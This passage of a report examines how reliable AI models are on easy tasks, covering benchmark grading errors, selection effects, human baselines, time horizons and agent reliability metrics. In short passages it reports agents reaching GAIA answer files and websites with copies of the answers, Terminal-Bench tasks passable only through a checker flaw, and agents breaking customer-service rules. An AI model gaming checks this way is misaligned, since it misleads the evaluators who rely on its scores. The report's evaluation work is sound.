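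The cleaning removed most of the apparent failures on some tests but few on others. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K, but only from 16.6 to 15.0 on the Winograd questions. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort setting, made no mistakes on ten of the fifteen tests, but it missed two of the 274 remaining GSM8K problems and five of the 195 Winograd questions. By the rule of three, even its perfect score on 273 SVAMP problems is compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.1%.

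Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern, which the researchers confirmed by generating more questions of the same type. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models chose the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up an answer even when the division left no remainder. In one problem, a school with 67 classrooms of 66 students each needs buses that seat six. The model correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then wrote that a fraction of a bus is impossible and rounded up to 738. It was more likely to make this error when the answer had few divisors, and did so about 20% of the time when the answer was prime. The same model solved 98% of the cleaned GSM8K problems, so someone whose work consisted of such divisions could not have learned of this weakness from its score.

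### Failures created by faulty questions

Faulty physics benchmarks have made models look worse than they are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks by faculty members and graduate researchers. On the three that draw on public exercises and exams, they checked 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and found that the model was at fault in only four.

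Many of the others were grading errors. In one problem, a rope is tied around three balls and a fourth rests on top. Each ball has weight $P$, and the solver must find the tension in the rope. The model's answer was $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by $\sqrt{6}$ gives the second. The marking program gave no credit because it compared how the expressions were written.

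The corrections also raised Sol's scores on harder tests written by experts. Its score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter physics, and from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*. The first increase is more convincing because the experts repaired 29 of the CMT questions and dropped only one, and Sol then solved more of them. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, they kept 116 of 202 questions. Sol gave about 95 accepted answers per run on the original set and 91 on the smaller one, so its score rose entirely because the set shrank. The higher score is justified only if the dropped questions were really faulty. The experts also audited only questions that Sol had failed. Any faulty question to which it gave the expected answer stayed in the test, so 78.7% is probably a little too high.

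Tests of agents have more parts that can fail. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks on a computer's command line and uses a program to check the results. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues examined 639 tasks from the construction of its third version. No agent had solved 125 of them legitimately. For 14 of these, the task author's own solution failed the check. For another eight, at least half of the failures came from the computing infrastructure, and on one such task all 18 attempts ended before the agent could do any real work. Agents could pass another four of the 125 only by exploiting a flaw in the checking program, and for 21 there was too little evidence that a correct solution would pass.

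That leaves 78 tasks, or 62%, on which the author's solution worked and the agents' failures may not be due to a faulty task. This is still weak assurance, because the author's solution had run only once for 53 of the 78. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues add that an agent may have got stuck setting up the software and never reached the part meant to be hard.

Faulty questions collect in hard tests partly because designers often discard questions that models get right. A question with a wrong answer key passes this filter unless a model makes the same mistake. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones, and no model gives an answer that matches a wrong key. Then 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones pass, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. Epoch AI notes that expert review for *Humanity's Last Exam* came only after this filter,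 which left reviewers to find the faulty questions that had passed.

Some benchmark designers check for flawed questions among those that models get wrong. *ARCH-B* (2026) describes a benchmark for models that handle pictures and text. Its designers generated 2,200 questions and set aside the 1,013 that at most two of four models got right. All four models missed 147 of these. Since such questions might be difficult, ambiguous or invalid, the designers reviewed the whole set by hand.

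Correcting the answer keys sharpens the contrast between models' performance on hard and easy tasks. Models are better at advanced physics than their published scores suggested, but they still fail some elementary questions.

### Questions kept because a model failed them

Even if its answer key is perfect, a test built from questions that models got wrong cannot show how often they fail in ordinary use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a distinction from software engineering between testing to find faults and testing to assess reliability. The inputs most likely to cause trouble are good for finding faults, but assessing reliability requires a sample that represents the intended use. Such a sample may reveal fewer new faults, but it gives better evidence of how often the system will fail.

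The difference can be large. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error on each of 900 easy questions and a 30% chance on each of another 100. If the designers give it four attempts at each question and keep every question it gets wrong at least once, they will keep, on average, about 35 of the first group and 76 of the second.

| Questions | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 3.9% |
| The 111 kept, during selection | 35% |
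| The same 111, on new attempts | 21% |

The error rate on the selected questions falls from 35% to 21% on new attempts, although the model has not changed. This is regression to the mean. Some questions entered the test because the model had an unlucky attempt, and it usually does better on those when it tries again. Comparing the two figures would therefore wrongly suggest that the model had improved. New attempts don't remove the selection effect, however, because questions the model was more likely to get wrong were also more likely to be selected. The 21% is accurate for the 111 selected questions but more than five times too high for the full 1,000.

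*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) measured a selection effect on four-option legal exam questions. The researchers had a model guess from the options alone and dropped the items it could guess. On the remaining items, the same model was right 20.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from picking at random, because the filter had removed its successes. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, still guessed 51.5% of the remaining items correctly.

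Humanity's First Exam has the same kind of filter, since Kelly and colleagues required at least one error in twenty answers from five models for each seed question. A question that the models get wrong 1% of the time has an 18% chance of qualifying, and one that they get wrong 10% of the time has an 88% chance. The filter therefore favours questions that gave the models of spring 2026 trouble, but it also admits some because of a single error. The variants were not filtered this way, so if models do markedly better on them, some of the seeds probably qualified through luck or because of their particular wording.

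GPT-6.2 Astra was not one of the five models used for filtering, so the filtering did not raise its 2.2% error rate by selecting questions it had missed by chance. But that rate still applies only to questions that earlier models had missed. Estimating Astra's error rate on elementary questions in general would require knowing how many candidate questions the five models answered without a mistake. If the filtering had removed nine out of ten candidates for that reason, and Astra answered all of those correctly, its error rate on all the candidates would be 0.22%. Even this would not be its error rate in everyday use, because the candidates were not a sample of what people ask.

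The public contest that Rojas describes repeats the selection with newer models. If a later version of the exam includes the winning questions, every current model could score lower without getting worse.

### How well people do, and who was tested

A claim that models fail where people succeed also depends on how well people do on the same tasks. The human scores for three tests of easy tasks come from small groups, and the models usually had more attempts than the people did.

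| Test | People | Average human score | Attempts by each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | 9 | 83.7% | Five runs, averaged |
| ActiveVision | 3 | 96.1% | One run at each effort setting |
| Humanity's First Exam | 4 per seed question | 90.8% | Six per prompt, scored by the all-attempts rule |

SimpleBench's makers themselves call nine people a small sample, and a different nine could have changed whether people or the best models were ahead.

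ActiveVision tested even fewer people, but they scored far higher than the best model. Zhang and colleagues had three participants each answer all 85 questions once, without help and at their own pace. They scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%, making ten mistakes in 255 answers, while the best model scored 10.6%. People willing to spend between 31 and 69 minutes on picture puzzles may be more patient than most, but no plausible choice of participants would close that gap.

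*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, in which models are compared with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to describe how they recruited people and how the human test differed from the model's. All three groups in the table are much smaller than the sample proposed in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*.

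According to Faisal, at least three of four raters answered each seed question in Humanity's First Exam correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers the exam's 136 seeds, the raters gave 50 wrong answers out of 544, no two of them on the same seed. The questions are easy in the sense that most people can answer each of them, but an individual still gets about one in eleven wrong. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt at each prompt, so it did better than the average rater if the variants are about as hard for people as the seeds.

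The 90.8% figure may also overstate human accuracy. If raters were that accurate on every seed, at least two of the four would miss about six of the 136 seeds by chance. There were no such seeds, so the designers presumably dropped them. In that case, regression to the mean applies to the human scores too, and if every question were equally hard for every rater, their true accuracy on the exam would be about 87%. The designers would then have selected questions for both machine failure and human success, and each choice makes people look better compared with models.

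The raters' accuracy comes from single attempts, not from the 16-answer rule that models face. If people had a 9.2% chance of getting each answer wrong, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time, barely above the weakest model's 18.6%. If each person always got certain families wrong and the others right, the average person would pass 90.8% of all families. That is the highest score people with this accuracy could get under the rule, and it is slightly below Astra's 92.4%. With only 136 families, the difference is too small to show that Astra is more reliable than people, but the exam provides no evidence that the average person would beat Astra.

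### Lapses of attention and repeatable errors

People's scores under the all-attempts rule would depend on why they make mistakes. Someone who misreads a sign while tired will probably read it correctly the next time, whereas someone who misunderstands the question will probably repeat the same wrong answer.

People make mistakes even on the simplest questions. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged where someone in a picture was looking. Seven of the 52 questions were attention checks, so simple that a focused person should not fail them. Participants who passed all seven still got about 0.7% of equally simple questions wrong. At that rate, if errors are independent, a person would answer 16 such questions in a row correctly 89% of the time. The 0.7% excludes everyone who failed a check, so the error rate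 among people in general is higher.

Other human errors are at least partly repeatable. In one question from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), Ali is facing Chicago and turns right, and people must say where Chicago is in relation to Ali. (It is to the left.) The researchers gave 70 people questions like this and later repeated the ones each person got wrong. The second answers were moderately consistent with the first, more so for some kinds of question than others. The errors were therefore a mixture of lapses and stable misunderstandings.

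The distinction between lapses and misunderstandings matters for anyone who replaces a person with a model. A second look or a colleague will catch most lapses, and on Humanity's First Exam most raters were right on each seed. Checking catches fewer errors when the checker shares the misunderstanding, and a second copy of the same model may share it.

To measure both kinds of error, researchers have to ask the same person more than once. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) did this on a small scale, asking people and models 42 questions three times each in random order. Each participant and model received a stability score for each question, which showed whether all three answers were equally right or wrong. But a person who gives the same answer twice may be remembering it, whereas a model without a stored memory starts afresh each time.

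*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) showed each participant a single test sentence with one question about it, to avoid fatigue and learning, and collected ten people's answers to each question. These answers are independent, but they cannot show whether the same person would fail twice.

The families of variants in Humanity's First Exam could help with both problems. Giving all 16 answers for all 136 families would take one person about 20 hours, at the half minute per question that people needed on ActiveVision. Each person could instead take four families and give 64 answers, spread over several days and mixed with unrelated questions so that they remembered less. With ten people for each family, the experiment would need 340 participants. The researchers could then report one score for all participants, to show how reliable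 people ordinarily are on these questions, and another for those who passed a set of attention checks, to show how reliable people are when they concentrate.

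## Whether models with higher benchmark scores are more reliable

A model that scores much higher than another on a benchmark is nearly always more reliable on that benchmark's questions, but a lead of a few points is a much weaker guide. Because buyers often choose among models with similar scores, a benchmark can rank models well overall and still give buyers little help. It is harder to tell whether a high score on difficult tests predicts reliability on easy tasks, because few researchers have tested the same models on both.

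### The same questions in many wordings

The most detailed comparison comes from Faghih and colleagues, who used a language model to change the sentence structure or tone of questions from six benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU, two sets of short factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA), a set of mathematics problems (MATH-500), and a test of whether models call software tools correctly (BFCL). The researchers then discarded near-copies and used other models to remove rewordings that changed the meaning. They kept only questions with at least five valid wordings and gave every wording to between 18 and 21 models.

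Their strictest measure is the reliable share, the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording. The table shows the median across models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on the original wording | Correct in every wording |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 58.2% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% |
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 0.5% |

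GSM8K is the closest of the six benchmarks to a test of easy tasks, because it consists of grade-school word problems. The median model solved about 94% of the problems in their original wording, but it got more than a fifth of the problems wrong in at least one wording. Even among the problems it solved in the original wording, it got 18% wrong in some other wording.

Faulty rewordings may explain part of this shortfall. People who checked 380 of the GSM8K rewordings agreed in 97.7% of cases that the meaning was unchanged. If the other 2.3% did change the meaning, a problem with six rewordings would have a 13% chance of including a faulty one. But all the models received the same wordings, so faulty rewordings affect comparisons between models less than they affect the scores themselves.

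### How well accuracy ranks the models

Faghih and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. This statistic takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the same model ahead:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that agree}-\text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the rankings by accuracy and by the reliable share, tau was between 0.83 and 0.93, depending on the benchmark. Twenty-one models make 210 pairs, so the rankings disagree on about 18 pairs when tau is 0.83 and about seven when it is 0.93.

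The two measures agree partly because of how they are defined. To count as reliable on a question, a model must get the original wording right along with the others, so its reliable share can never exceed its accuracy. Both measures also use the same questions. The high tau therefore shows that a model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts how reliably it answers that benchmark's questions, but not that success on graduate-level physics predicts success on easy tasks such as counting mugs.

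The models also differed greatly in ability, which makes them easier to rank. They ranged from Qwen3 0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to GPT-4.1. Most were small or older models. The newest was GPT-5.4 mini, and none was a frontier model by late 2026.

### Why close scores are a weak guide

The rankings agree much less when models have similar scores. Faghih and colleagues found 164 pairs of models whose accuracy on a benchmark differed by three points or less. In 40 of these pairs (24%), the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share. Chance could explain many of these reversals, since only 16 were statistically significant.

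Differences in dependability were also larger than differences in accuracy in 143 of the 164 pairs. On GSM8K, four models were within 2.8 points of each other in accuracy, but their reliable shares differed by up to 11.1 points.

Accuracy did far better on the remaining pairs. The 164 close pairs came from five benchmarks, which have 973 pairs of models in total. The comparison leaves out SimpleQA, which was too hard for it to mean much. Even if tau had been only 0.83 on all five benchmarks, the rankings would have disagreed on about 83 pairs, 40 of them close pairs. That leaves at most 43 disagreements among the other 809 pairs, or about 5%.

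An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose each extra point of accuracy raises the reliable share by two points on average, but individual models deviate from this by about three points in either direction (one standard deviation). The chance that the more accurate of two models is less reliable then falls quickly as the gap in accuracy grows.

| Gap in accuracy | Chance that the more accurate model has the smaller reliable share |
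|---|---|
| 1 point | 32% |
| 1.4 points | 25% |
| 3 points | 8% |
| 5 points | 1% |

The deviations are the same size in every row, so only a large gap in accuracy outweighs them. The median gap among the 164 close pairs was 1.4 points. For a gap of that size, the example gives a figure near the observed 24%.

The correlation likewise depends on the range of models. If accuracy varies across models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the example gives a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy and the reliable share. If the standard deviation is only one point, the correlation is 0.55. A researcher who tests models of all sizes and a buyer who compares three leading ones can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same benchmark.

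Testers could measure the reliable share with little extra effort. Faghih and colleagues calculate that asking half the questions in two wordings each takes as many prompts as an ordinary test. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this nearly always estimated the share answered correctly in both wordings to within five points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness, but often not to separate two close competitors, whose reliable shares typically differed by 3.8 points.

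### What happens when developers improve a model

Comparing different models does not show whether the changes that raise a model's score also make it more reliable, so Faghih and colleagues compared each model with the next larger one in its family. On average, the larger model had higher accuracy and a higher reliable share on all five benchmarks.

On GSM8K, moving up one model size raised average accuracy from 88.0% to 94.6% and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording from 67.7% to 81.0%. The second figure rose by more points, but it had more room to improve. Measured by the proportional drop in failures, reliability improved less than accuracy. The share of original questions that models got wrong fell by 55%, while the share that they got wrong in at least one wording fell by 41%.

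When the researchers turned on step-by-step reasoning in six Qwen3 models, the reliable share rose on GSM8K and fell on MMLU for all six. The 8-billion-parameter model became 6.2 points more accurate on MMLU while its reliable share fell by 4.4 points, so accuracy alone would have made the change look like an improvement.

In a 2024 paper in Nature, Zhou and colleagues compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Early models often avoided a question by declining to answer or giving an irrelevant reply. Later models more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people who checked the answers frequently missed the errors.

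A new model can score higher than its predecessor while giving more wrong answers. Suppose an early model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, declines 40 and gets 20 wrong. Its successor answers all 100, getting 65 right and 35 wrong. Accuracy rises from 40% to 65%, but a user who trusts every answer now acts on 35 mistakes instead of 20.

The findings of Zhou and colleagues hold only in part for later models. They found that larger models handled different phrasings better, though some inconsistency remained, and Faghih and colleagues' scaling results agree. Zhou and colleagues also found that models had almost no range of difficulty without errors, but this finding needs more qualification. Models still make mistakes on easy questions, but testing now finds no errors in some large areas. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra made no errors in at least 121 families of Humanity's First Exam.

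It is harder to tell whether newer models still guess when they should decline, because most benchmarks score a refusal the same as a wrong answer. The Intelligence Index, a widely used general ranking, is a partial exception. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, 10% of the total score comes from accuracy on 3,000 factual questions and another 5% from avoiding hallucinations (made-up answers) on them. A wrong guess can therefore lower a model's score, but accuracy still counts for twice as much as avoiding hallucinations.

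### A general ranking and an easy-task ranking

The Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge, can also be used to compare current models' performance on hard tasks with their reliability on easy ones. Four leading models are ranked in both Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the results of Humanity's First Exam.

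| Model | Intelligence Index | Family pass^4 on Humanity's First Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | First | 73.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Second, about 62 | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | At least 85% |

Two of the figures are estimates. GPT-6.2 Astra's score is estimated at 62 because Artificial Analysis puts it five points above GPT-6 Astra, which tied with Sol at 57. Sol's exam score must be at least 85% because Sol came second and the top five averaged 85.8%.

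The two rankings agree on only two of the six pairs of models, with both placing Astra ahead of Carbon and Sol. Kendall's tau is therefore −0.33. Four models are too few for this to mean much, since two random rankings of four models would disagree on at least four pairs 38% of the time. The negative sign also depends on Fable. Without it, the rankings agree on two of three pairs and tau is +0.33.

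All four models are also near the top of the index, where a weak correlation is expected. The weakest model on the exam scored 18.6%, and adding the cheaper models to the comparison would probably make the two rankings agree more closely.

Fable, the model at the top of the general ranking, scored nearly 19 points below Astra on the exam. That difference is too large to be explained by which 136 families were chosen. A buyer who relied on the general ranking would have picked a clearly less dependable model for these elementary questions.

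The most likely reason is that the exam relies heavily on images, while Artificial Analysis describes its index as primarily text-based and tests image input separately. Fable may be worse than its competitors at interpreting images without being worse at easy tasks in general. Comparing the models on just the exam's text-only families would help settle this.

Another result suggests that Fable's strengths don't extend equally to every kind of task. On an early version of Artificial Analysis's robotics test, which measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world, Astra scored 79, Sol 78 and Fable 75. These differences are small, but the models rank in the same order as on Humanity's First Exam.

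Requiring repeated success may matter less for the order of the models. Faisal gives single-attempt scores of 97.8% for Astra, 97.3% for Sol and 96.8% for Gemini 4 Neon, and the three models rank in the same order under the strict rule. The strict rule mainly widens the gaps between the leading models. The top five were about two points apart on a single attempt and 12 points apart on family pass^4. Similarly, the models tested by Faghih and colleagues differed more in dependability than in accuracy.

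Differences in reasoning effort could also have affected the comparison. The index ranks each model at its highest effort setting, but the exam may have tested some models at a different setting.

General rankings don't always agree with each other either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering, which makes up much of the Intelligence Index's coding category. Which model ranks first overall therefore depends partly on how much weight a benchmark's designers give each field.

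### One general ability or several

Even benchmarks in different subjects tend to rank models similarly when the range of models is wide. One explanation is that a single general ability, called a general factor, underlies most scores. Psychologists use the same idea to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

The Epoch AI Capabilities Index uses this idea to place models on one scale, even if they have not all taken the same tests. The underlying model assumes that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$:

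$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

where $a$ is a positive number that shows how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A score of 95% requires $a(C-D)$ to be 2.9, and a score of 99.9% requires it to be 6.9. To go from one failure in 20 to one in 1,000 on an easy test, a model's capability must therefore rise to more than twice as far above the test's difficulty.

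If this account were complete, high scores on hard tests would be good evidence of reliability on easy ones. Every increase in capability would reduce mistakes on easy tasks, and all benchmarks would rank the models in the same order, apart from chance differences.

Some evidence fits this prediction. On average, larger models did better on each of the five benchmarks that Faghih and colleagues compared. Google's Gemini models also improved on both hard and easy tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 146 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 23 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the text questions of Blind-Spots-Bench.

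Those two models are nine points apart on the index, and smaller gaps are less certain. Gemini 3 Flash lies between them at 151, with a range of 146 to 158 that overlaps the ranges of both. The index is therefore not precise enough to show with confidence which of the neighbouring models is more capable, let alone which is more reliable.

Other results show that a single factor is not enough to explain benchmark scores. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen3 models raised their average accuracy on four benchmarks and lowered it on MMLU. A change in one general ability would have moved all five scores in the same direction. Fable's exam result is also hard to explain with a single factor. Even if Fable's lead over Astra on the Intelligence Index were due to chance and the two models were equally capable, a single factor would predict similar exam scores, but their scores were 19 points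 apart.

A general factor can still explain most of the variation among a wide range of models, because the weakest models are worse than the strongest at almost everything. General ability varies less among the strongest models, so strengths and weaknesses in particular skills, such as reading pictures or writing software, account for more of the differences between them.

Some researchers therefore use separate scales to rate how much each question demands of abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and attention. They then estimate the level on each scale at which a model starts to fail. The question about coffee mugs would rate low on knowledge and reasoning but higher on visual attention. A user could tell from these estimates that a model is likely to miscount the mugs, even if it has the best average score.

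## Repeated runs of agents on multi-step tasks

An agent may have to find a file, compare it with an email, update a spreadsheet and write a reply before anyone sees a result. A person would find each step easy, but one mistake can spoil the whole task, so an agent that rarely makes mistakes on single steps can still fail often on complete tasks.

### How errors add up and how agents recover

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes $n$ steps without an error with probability $p^n$. At 98% per step, it completes ten steps 82% of the time and fifty steps 36% of the time. To complete fifty steps 95% of the time, it would need to get 99.9% of steps right.

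This assumes that every error ruins the task. Agents can often notice a mistake and correct it. If an agent makes an error on a share $e$ of steps and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, its chance of success is

$$[1-e(1-r)]^n.$$

The table shows the effect for an agent that makes an error on 2% of steps.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
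| 50% | 90% | 61% |
| 90% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 99% |

In this formula, repairing half the errors has the same effect as making half as many. But some errors are much easier to repair than others. An agent usually gets an error message when a database query fails, but not when it misreads a date, and it may be unable to reverse a payment.

Errors also depend on each other. An agent that opens an outdated price list at the third step may carry out the next twenty steps correctly and still send a wrong quotation. Another agent may always fail at one kind of step and never at any other. It could get 98% of all steps right but would fail every task that includes that kind of step and complete all the others.

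### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success rates fall as tasks get longer. It rates software tasks by how long they take people and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. An 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of summer 2025. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. For GPT-5 to succeed four times in five instead of half the time, its tasks had to be less than a fifth as long.

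Compounding alone would produce a smaller difference. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, GPT-5's 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. The measured horizon was shorter, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for the model, and that it fails some short ones for reasons other than their length.

In its standard analysis, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. If the S-shaped curve through GPT-5's two horizons continued to shorter tasks, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks that take people about half a minute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a reason to distrust this extrapolation: across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for the systems hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes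 and tasks that take them 30. Within that range, shortening a task may therefore do little to make a model more reliable, so testers have to measure success on very short tasks directly.

Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly saturated the test and few of the tasks were that long. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons was the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was a little over two hours.

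On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

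The horizon lengths also depend on how METR estimates human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. An error that multiplied all human times by the same factor would not change the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, so GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 is more certain than either horizon.

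### Five runs, five wordings and deliberate faults

A time horizon shows how often a model succeeds on tasks of a given length, but not whether it would succeed again on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues tested this in a paper first released in February 2026 and later published in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

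The models worked as agents on 165 of GAIA's questions for AI assistants and on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service test. A program marks the τ-bench tasks by comparing the final database with the correct one. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. With only 26 tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly eight percentage points.

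Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in its answers, leaving only small variations in how the provider's computers carry out the calculations. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence.

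The twelve metrics fall under four headings. *Consistency* is the average of three scores for the agent's outcomes, its actions, and its use of time and money. The outcome score is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ described earlier, with $p$ estimated from the five runs. The action score compares the types and order of the agent's actions across runs.

*Robustness* compares accuracy under changed and original conditions:

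$$\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{original accuracy}},\,1\right).$$

The researchers calculate this ratio separately for tool failures, format changes and paraphrases, and average the three results.

*Predictability* concerns whether an agent's confidence shows when it will fail. If $c_i$ is its confidence on task $i$, from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

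$$\text{predictability}=1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks. The average of the squared differences is called the Brier score. A failure at 90% confidence costs 0.81, while a failure at 30% confidence costs only 0.09.

To score *safety*, the researchers multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, by the average severity of the violations, and subtract the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

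### Where the agents were dependable

Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose markedly but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer-service tasks are more structured.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that the researchers maintain, gives detailed scores for 15 agents. Eight of them scored 1.00 for tool failures, meaning that the failures did not measurably lower their accuracy, and the lowest score was 0.81. Agents can therefore recover well from errors that produce a message. Rewording the requests lowered accuracy more. Scores for this ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy.

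Agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order of those actions. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better than older models' did. But a user deciding which results to check needs the agent to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. To measure this, the researchers paired every success with every failure and calculated the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent succeeded on 80.0% of tasks but scored only 0.54, so its confidence barely helped identify the 20% it failed.

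The newest models broke the customer-service rules least often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

### A faulty formula and leaked answers

On the tracker, the researchers describe two faults in the first version of the paper. Outcome consistency was meant to fall smoothly from 1 to 0 as the runs of a task disagreed more. The original formula divided the variance of the runs by the largest possible variance at the same success rate and subtracted the result from 1. But its estimate of the runs' variance was too large for this purpose by a factor of $K/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of runs. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 whenever the runs disagreed at all, so the formula gave $1-1.25=-0.25$, which the program replaced with zero.

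The score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. A task with four successes out of five got zero, the same as one with three. Under the corrected formula, $(2p-1)^2$, the task with four successes gets 0.36 and the one with three gets 0.04.

The corrected score errs in the other direction as an estimate of an agent's long-run consistency. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score zero, but five runs can never split evenly, and its average score would be 0.2. The researchers chose the formula to describe the runs they had observed, which is reasonable, but the scores are not comparable with those from a study that used more runs.

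The second fault was that agents could reach the answers to GAIA questions. Each task's folder also contained a file with the correct answer. File paths revealed the benchmark's name, and many agents went directly to websites with copies of the answers. The researchers removed the answers, changed the paths and blocked the common copies. They also fixed a missing program component, whose absence had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The leaks could have raised accuracy while the missing component lowered it, so the net effect on the original scores is unclear.

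The main finding, that accuracy rose faster than the overall reliability score, held after both faults were corrected and newer models were added. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The very low consistency scores in the first version came partly from the formula, so they are not sound measurements of consistency.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

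Across the 15 agents in the tracker's table, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, so more accurate agents are usually more reliable. Reliability can still improve more slowly than accuracy, because a correlation measures how closely two scores move together, not how much one changes with the other.

| Score | Correlation with accuracy | Rise for ten more points of accuracy |
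|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.54 | 0.012 |
| Predictability | 0.93 | 0.059 |
| Robustness | 0.31 | 0.007 |
| Overall reliability | 0.92 | 0.026 |

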